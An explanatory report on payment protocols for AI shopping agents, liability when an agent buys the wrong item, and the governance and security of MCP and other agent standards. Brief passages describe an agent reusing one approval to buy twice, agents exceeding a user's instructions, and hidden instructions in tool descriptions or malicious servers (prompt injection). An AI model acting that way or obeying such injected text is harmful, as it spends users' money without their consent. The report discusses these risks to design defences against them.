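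AP2 adds signed statements called mandates to a purchase. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may spend. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns duties to the shopping agent, the shop, the shop's payment processor, a credential provider and a trusted surface. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's card details. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the buyer the terms and collects their approval, and it may not use a language model.

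If Anna is away when the assistant finds the shoes, the purchase works like this:

1. The assistant turns her request into conditions, such as running shoes, size 39, at most $200. The trusted surface shows them to Anna, and she signs. These "open" mandates also name the assistant's public key, so that no other program can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The assistant fills a basket at the shop. The shop signs a list of its contents, including the $180 price, and returns it.
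3. The assistant signs "closed" mandates for this basket. Each contains a hash of the list that the shop signed.
4. The credential provider checks the signatures and Anna's spending limit, then releases a payment credential. A card network may check them too.
5. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets Anna's conditions for the goods. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this basket and takes the payment.
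6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, whether they accept or refuse.

If Anna is present, she sees the final basket and approves it herself. AP2's designers accept that an ordinary checkout page can often handle this step.

According to PayPal's description of an earlier version, the Payment Mandate is sent with the authorization request, so the issuing bank can see that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The shop gets only the conditions it has to check. It can confirm the shoe size but doesn't learn that Anna would have paid $200, so it can't raise its price to match.

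Ordinary code has to make these checks, so each condition must be in a form that software can compare. Size 39 and $200 are easy to compare. "Waterproof" works only if the mandate and the shop's product data describe it in a compatible way. AP2 also leaves the assistant to turn Anna's request into conditions. If the assistant omits "waterproof" and Anna signs without noticing, the wrong pair will pass every check.

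An agent could also try to use one approval twice, buying two pairs at $180 each under a $200 limit. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the same open mandates again unless the first attempt failed. But this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider sees both requests and could refuse the second if it tracks which mandates have been used.

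In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what Anna signed and what the shop offered. The specification does not cover how to decide the dispute, or how one shopping agent could pass its mandate to another.

### Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and Coinbase

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, helps shops tell approved agents from other bots. It uses the same signing standard as Web Bot Auth. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent can also send signed data that links it to an existing customer and to the payment details. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, banks receive a separate identifier for purchases by agents and a payment token that replaces the card number and is tied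 to one agent.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents and gives them payment tokens. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and announced in March 2026, adds a tamper-resistant record linking the customer's identity and instructions to the agent's actions. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that the company needs to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy.

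OpenAI and the payment company Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which limits each payment token to one shop and one basket total. The AI model never handles the card number. A thief who stole a $180 token for a shoe shop couldn't spend it elsewhere, but the token would still work if the order were for the wrong shoes.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed x402, a protocol that doesn't use cards. A web server replies to an agent's request with the code 402, long reserved for "payment required". The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to hold a steady value against the dollar or another currency. The payment settles immediately, with no chargeback. That can suit a one-cent fee for reading a web page, because disputing the fee would cost more than a cent.

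| Scheme | Who verifies the agent | What the bank can see | Who bears a disputed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Credential provider and shop, using mandates | A signed Payment Mandate | AP2 doesn't decide; the payment method's rules apply |
| Visa | Shop, using Visa's registry | An agent identifier and a token tied to the agent | Cardholder answers for the agent, but ordinary disputes remain |
| Mastercard | Mastercard, through registration | A token and, with Verifiable Intent, a record of instructions | Ordinary card rules |
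| ACP | Chiefly the company that issues the token | A token for one shop and total | Ordinary card rules |
| x402 | Nobody has to | Nothing, since no card issuer takes part | Buyer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

Companies can combine these schemes. A shop could recognize an agent through Visa's registry and also check an AP2 mandate. Visa has said it is working with Coinbase to make its protocol work with x402.

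The card rules cover fraud better than mistakes. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay expects the issuing bank to carry the fraud risk when an agent authenticates properly and uses a valid token, as the bank does for other token payments. Worldpay also notes that no liability shift exists yet for agents.

### Disputing the wrong shoes

If Anna paid with a debit card from an American bank, a federal rule, Regulation E, limits her loss from unauthorized payments to $50 if she reports them within two business days and usually to $500 after that. But *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the law presumes a payment is authorized if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she wanted.

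Under the official interpretation, a customer likewise pays when a relative borrows her card and overspends, until she tells the bank that the relative may no longer use it. Regulators have not decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. As Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out, Anna would also have to show that she received no benefit, but she received a new pair of shoes. Her claim that the payment was unauthorized would therefore probably fail.

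A credit card gives Anna a better chance. The $50 limit on unauthorized use probably won't help, since the law treats a purchase made with implied or apparent authority as authorized. But she can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If she refuses the shoes and the shop keeps her money, she can write to her bank within 60 days of the first statement that lists the charge. The bank then has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute.

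The shop will answer that it delivered what the assistant ordered. If "waterproof" is missing from the mandate, the AP2 record supports the shop. If Anna signed a mandate that included it and the shop sent the ordinary pair anyway, the record supports her, because the shop should have refused the basket.

With x402, the $180 reaches the shop before Anna learns of the mistake, and she has no bank to ask for it back. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse payments, but FBT Gibbons notes that they usually do so only when a court or the police ask. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, gives customers no dispute procedure like the one for debit cards. Anna can ask the shop for a refund, or sue the shop or the assistant's provider, but suing is rarely worthwhile for $180.

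The difference matters most when the seller is dishonest:

| Payment | The wrong pair arrives | Nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Claim of unauthorized use probably fails; a return may work | Anna can ask her bank for a chargeback |
| Credit card | Anna has a case if she refuses the goods | Anna can dispute the charge by law |
| x402 | Refund only if the shop agrees | Anna loses $180 unless she can recover it from the seller |

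### Who should pay for an agent's mistake

Visa released a new framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). In Chargeflow's summary of the October edition of the rules, Visa can disqualify an agent provider, which must verify the customer's identity and get consent, put an expiry date on instructions, use only the customer's criteria, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days.

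The same rules make the cardholder responsible for what the provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*). The rules add no dispute procedure for agents. TinyFish also notes that an order confirmation records what the agent bought, but not how it interpreted the instruction. Visa's rule cannot remove Anna's rights under federal law, but those rights may not cover the mistake, as her debit card claim shows.

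Visa's rule works differently from the 2015 liability shift for chip cards, when a shop that bore the new losses could avoid most of them by buying a chip terminal. Anna can set a lower spending limit or ask to approve each order, but she can't fix a model that misreads her instructions. The provider can improve the model, but the rule gives it little financial reason to do so beyond the risk of losing customers or being disqualified.

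At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. That would put the loss on the party best able to prevent it. But customers who regretted a purchase could blame the agent, and a provider would need evidence of what they had asked for. It would also be expensive, since one unrecovered $180 mistake would use up nine months of revenue from a customer paying $20 a month. Providers would probably respond by asking customers to confirm more purchases.

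No law in force in the United States, the EU or Britain specifically covers purchases by agents. In March 2026 the Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* urged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation E, to extend dispute rights to agents' mistakes. As of November, Chargeflow had found no rule or guidance from the bureau. In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposed new laws on AI agents for now, but warned companies against using agents to escape blame. The British Treasury closed a consultation on agent payments on 6 October and had not published its response by mid-November.

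The European Commission went further on 11 November, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Providers of shopping agents would have to let customers choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases (for example, those above a set price) or none. A provider paid to suggest a purchase would have to disclose the payment and get the customer's confirmation whatever the setting. Customers would keep their consumer rights even if they let the agent buy alone. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal, which would apply only 12 months after the final law takes effect.

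### How much agents buy now

Many people already have an agent that could spend their money. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Dots can buy things through accounts that users connect. Meta's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts by October (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). These facts don't show how many people let either agent pay.

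The payment companies' own reports suggest that agents make few purchases. By December 2025, Visa's partners had completed only hundreds of real purchases by agents, in controlled pilots. In July 2026 Visa (2026) announced live purchases in Europe. More than 30 card issuers but only four merchants took part, according to TinyFish. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported in September that people were using AI to shop but not yet to pay. A month later Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

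On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first for American subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan. Users approve each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan, which gives them a chance to notice a wrong item before they pay. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and purchases approved in advance, but has given no date.

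## Who decides agent standards, and whether there is still time

Few agents make payments yet, so Visa, Google and OpenAI can still change their payment protocols easily. MCP is already widely used. Bucknall and colleagues argue that adding security to it will get harder the longer its maintainers wait, and that a handful of companies control the decision to add it.

### Why delay raises the cost

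They describe other obstacles besides old versions and unrewarded early adopters. Checking signatures takes computing time, and operators must install a change without interrupting their service. Buyers who are used to the price of an insecure product may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had nothing cheaper existed.

HTTPS, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI all spread slowly after engineers had finished the technical work, which shows that a retrofit can take decades. It does not always take that long, since DMARC records spread abruptly once Gmail and Yahoo required them.

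Bucknall and colleagues say they have not shown that MCP has a security deficit today. They argue that the conditions for one exist and call for studies to measure it. The survey of remote servers by Zhou and colleagues found many faults, but it covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the problem is growing.

They also advise treating the internet's difficulties as the minimum that agent protocols could face. MCP's rapid growth supports this, but developers also update agent software far more often than owners updated mail servers in the 1990s. Some of the worst weaknesses, such as prompt injection, have no reliable fix yet, so nobody could have built one into the protocols early on.

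### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The IETF, which published the standards for HTTPS, DMARC and robots.txt, has no members. Anyone can join a working group. The group's chairs decide when it has reached "rough consensus", often after asking the people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. A steering group then approves the finished standard.

Each year the IETF draws ten people at random from participants who meet certain conditions, such as having attended three of its last five meetings. This nominating committee fills the senior posts, mostly for two-year terms. If twenty eligible participants petition to remove a leader, the IETF forms a recall committee in the same way, and that committee can dismiss the leader by a three-quarters vote.

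Critics say the IETF is less open than these rules suggest. Companies can pay employees to take part full-time "as individuals", which smaller organizations can't afford. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of drafts. Writing a draft doesn't guarantee its approval, but a group can only approve what someone has written. Other critics say a confrontational style of argument drives away non-profit groups. Even at its most open, the IETF has only a few thousand engineers making decisions for billions of users.

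### Who controls MCP

The Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation now looks after MCP, A2A and four other projects. Its top tier is limited to eight "platinum" members, which pay Agentic AI Foundation dues of at least $350,000. The eight are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

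Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The gold members share one board seat, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the original projects, can each veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional platinum seats and new projects.

The board's chair, who works for Amazon Web Services, wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) that the gold members' seat strengthened "inclusive, community-driven governance". Members of every tier can join the foundation's working groups, including one on identity and trust, and anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings. But working group members can only propose solutions, and the board and committee decide.

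MCP also has its own hierarchy, in which two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint and remove the six other core maintainers. The Model Context Protocol rules describe the lead role as "held for life", but in practice the role has no fixed term, since one of the two original leads has already stepped back. In April 2026 a Model Context Protocol (2026) update announced that Den Delimarsky had joined David Soria Parra, the remaining founder, as a lead.

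| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | Ten participants drawn at random | Eight companies, plus one seat for gold members | The lead maintainers |
| How ordinary participants can remove a leader | Petition by 20, then a three-quarters committee vote | No procedure | No procedure |
| Who can block changes to the rules | No single company | Anthropic, Block or OpenAI, for three years | Either lead maintainer |

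Only the leads may propose changes to MCP's governance. Each change also needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's approval. If both leads support a change, they need four more votes, all from core maintainers whom the leads can remove.

Soria Parra (2025) defended these rules in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, arguing that elections could be slow and disruptive during a change of leadership and that letting every maintainer propose amendments could make the project unstable. A 30-day comment period seemed excessive, so the minimum is five days, which is supposed to be enough to include a regular meeting. But the core maintainers meet every two weeks, so five days will often pass without a meeting.

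According to the Model Context Protocol governance page, seats belong to individuals rather than their employers, much as at the IETF. Bucknall and colleagues found that all the leaders work for the eight platinum companies, and that one of them also chairs the foundation's technical committee.

Other Linux Foundation projects also share power more widely, and they may be a fairer comparison for a two-year-old project than the IETF. Active contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, elect its seven-member steering committee. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, has a lead maintainer for life too, but its core maintainers can vote that person out.

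### Does central control make MCP safer?

Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors, or refuse a security measure their employers dislike, though they don't claim that anyone has abused this power. The closest example is the dispute over commands that start local servers, in which the maintainers adopted Anthropic's position that the protocol needed no fix. That position was defensible, but developers who disagreed had no vote. They could copy MCP and develop a rival version, but many of the companies that might support one already belong to the foundation.

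Bucknall and colleagues also concede that central control could improve security, because a small group can prioritize a fix without having to persuade everyone else. Two cases give this some support. Within 16 months, MCP's maintainers introduced a flawed method of registering clients, recommended a replacement and deprecated the original. The IETF group that began repairing DMARC in 2014 published its revision almost 12 years later. But DMARC was harder to change, because its users included millions of domain owners and mailing lists that the group did not control.

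A small group can also change the text of a standard much faster than the systems that use it can be updated. For those updates, a protocol's leaders need server operators to cooperate, and developers who had no say in a rule may be less willing to adopt it.

### The case against standardizing early

In the 1980s the main rival to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols from the International Organization for Standardization and the CCITT, the forerunner of the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm. The European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and the computer maker DEC backed it.

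OSI's committees aimed to write complete specifications before anyone had built working versions. National delegations with competing interests added so much complexity that engineers struggled to build compatible products. The IETF required working software with each proposal and revised its protocols as people used them. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over TCP/IP. After the web took off, replacing TCP/IP became practically impossible, and US and European rules that favoured OSI lapsed.

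The card industry's elaborate SET standard ran into similar trouble. A group that designs a full identity system for agents today could repeat the mistake. But TCP/IP won without a reliable way to check who sent a message, which still causes problems for its users. OSI did produce X.509, the certificate format that HTTPS relies on.

Changes to MCP show how hard it is to predict what a protocol will need. Its maintainers added a way to send requests in batches in March 2025 and removed it three months later. The same March release introduced a registration method that they later deprecated. If a government had required agents to follow that version, it would have required them to include a security flaw.

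Companies are also still competing to set the standards. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists rival proposals from IBM, Cisco, OpenAI and others for connecting agents, and quotes a Forrester analyst who calls the situation a "land grab". One new protocol, Agentic Resource Discovery, covers how agents find services. It comes mainly from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Branscombe notes that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find.

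A government that makes a standard compulsory at this stage may entrench the companies that wrote it. Large companies can afford engineers to attend meetings and lawyers to prove compliance, so they might accept costly requirements that would keep smaller competitors out. This is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and how detailed they are, but it is a weaker argument against simple protections that any developer can add, such as refusing a token meant for another server.

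### How far lock-in has gone

Adoption of MCP is growing quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the official software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, nearly eight times as many as a year earlier. An unknown share of these downloads came from automated systems. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) measures use more directly, but for only one company. It reports that ChatGPT users' agents made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January.

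*The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counted 64,935 servers in the official registry in November. But The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, quotes an estimate that perhaps ten public servers get heavy use, while most servers are private and inside companies. A few large operators could therefore quickly upgrade the servers that handle much of the public traffic. Nobody outside a company can tell whether its private servers are out of date.

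The maintainers have also made it harder for themselves to change the protocol suddenly. As late as July 2026, Zuplo points out, they could remove sessions without a deprecation period. A rule they adopted that month normally requires a twelve-month wait before such a removal. The core maintainers can cut the wait to 90 days if attackers are exploiting a flaw that has no other remedy.

The release calendar adds to the wait. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced in November that new versions would come out every six months. The Model Context Protocol blog gives 30 March and 28 September 2027 as the dates for the next two. The table compares the registration method deprecated in July with a hypothetical feature that proves dangerous and is deprecated in March 2027.

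| | Old registration method | Dangerous feature |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | 28 July 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Minimum wait | 12 months | 90 days |
| Wait ends | 28 July 2027 | 28 June 2027 |
| Next scheduled release | 28 September 2027 | 28 September 2027 |
| Time from deprecation to removal | 14 months | 6 months |

The maintainers could shorten the second case with an extra release. In the first case, they do not have to remove the method and may keep it for longer. Removing a feature from the specification also does not switch it off in software that people already run.

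The 12-month rule was a compromise. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced it, large companies had complained that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt", but developers needed time to adapt. The project also has no shared data on which features people use, according to the proposal, so the maintainers can't measure how many systems a change would break or how many have moved to a safer version.

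MCP's core maintainers could still add a compulsory check to the specification in 2027 if they agreed on one. Installed systems are harder to change, and it is probably already too late to switch everyone on one day. But most of these systems are less than two years old and come from developers who still update them, so MCP is much easier to repair than email was in 2004. It is uncertain how long this will last, and each release that leaves a check optional means operators will have more servers to fix later.

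### Who could act now

Bucknall and colleagues take three lessons from HTTPS, which spread through free certificates, browser warnings and a federal order. They suggest similar steps for agent protocols, but note that these steps can spread a security feature only after the specification defines it. Many important features have not yet been defined.

MCP's maintainers could act fastest by changing the defaults in the official software kits. The July policy requires the best-supported kits to mark deprecated features in their next release, even for developers who use an older version of the protocol. These kits should also display a warning when a program uses a deprecated feature. Bucknall and colleagues propose also warning users when their agent connects to an unverified server.

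There is strong evidence that defaults matter. Most home routers run on the settings they came with, and developers spread the weakness in how MCP hosts start local programs because they inherited it from the official kits. But warnings work only if they are rare. So many remote servers have no login that users would soon learn to click past a warning about each one. Developers who don't use the official kits would see no warning.

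MCP's official registry relies on its community to report bad servers and has postponed both scanning their code and checking tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Its maintainers could add these checks. Assistant makers could go further and refuse to connect to unlisted servers, as browsers refuse certificates from authorities they don't trust. The registry would have to check every new version, because a server can turn malicious later, as the Postmark server did. It would also miss private servers, and whoever ran it would gain the power to exclude competitors.

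Anyone, including a university or a non-profit, could build free tools to check servers' login settings. Software can easily test for many of the faults Zhou and colleagues found, such as accepting any callback address. But few operators corrected their SPF records when researchers emailed them about faults, so a tool that repaired the settings, much as Let's Encrypt software installs and renews certificates, would probably help more than one that only reported faults to the server's owner.

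Government agencies and large companies could refuse to buy agent software that fails certain checks. The best precedent is the 2015 White House order on HTTPS. The NSA's MCP guidance already contains recommendations that agencies could write into contracts. According to TechIntelPro, the US Army and two national laboratories have joined the Agentic AI Foundation as associate members. Associates have no vote, so the Army's contracts probably give it more influence than its membership. Buyers can't yet require a common log format because no one has written one.

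In February 2026 NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026), by Forrester, a research firm that advises companies, describes the initiative's three aims as helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agent security and identity. Forrester thinks the most serious gap is a standard record of an agent's identity and permissions that stays with it as it moves between systems. NIST could bring competing companies together to write one.

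There is little evidence yet that it will succeed, since its work so far is not binding. NIST and the FTC held a similar meeting on email authentication in 2004, but most domain owners ignored the resulting standards until large mailbox providers refused their mail. MCP's maintainers may be receptive, since *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organizations among five priorities for future versions.

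The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have begun work on standards for agents. Governments have a formal role in the ITU, unlike in the IETF, so it could give countries without a large AI company more say. But official backing counts for little when a rival is already in wide use, as the OSI networking standards showed. The new agent standards would have a better chance if governments wrote them into purchasing rules, or if the standards described how to test existing protocols instead of replacing them.

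Lawmakers could require a result without choosing a protocol. Europe did this with strong customer authentication for payments, and California with its rules on Global Privacy Control. In both cases, companies that failed to comply could lose money.

A law could make an AI agent's operator pay for any action it can't show the user authorized. That would give operators a reason to keep good records, whichever protocol they used. Legislators would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a small developer might struggle more than OpenAI with the cost of keeping it. The EU's postponed logging rules for high-risk AI systems come close to this approach, but many agents fall outside them.
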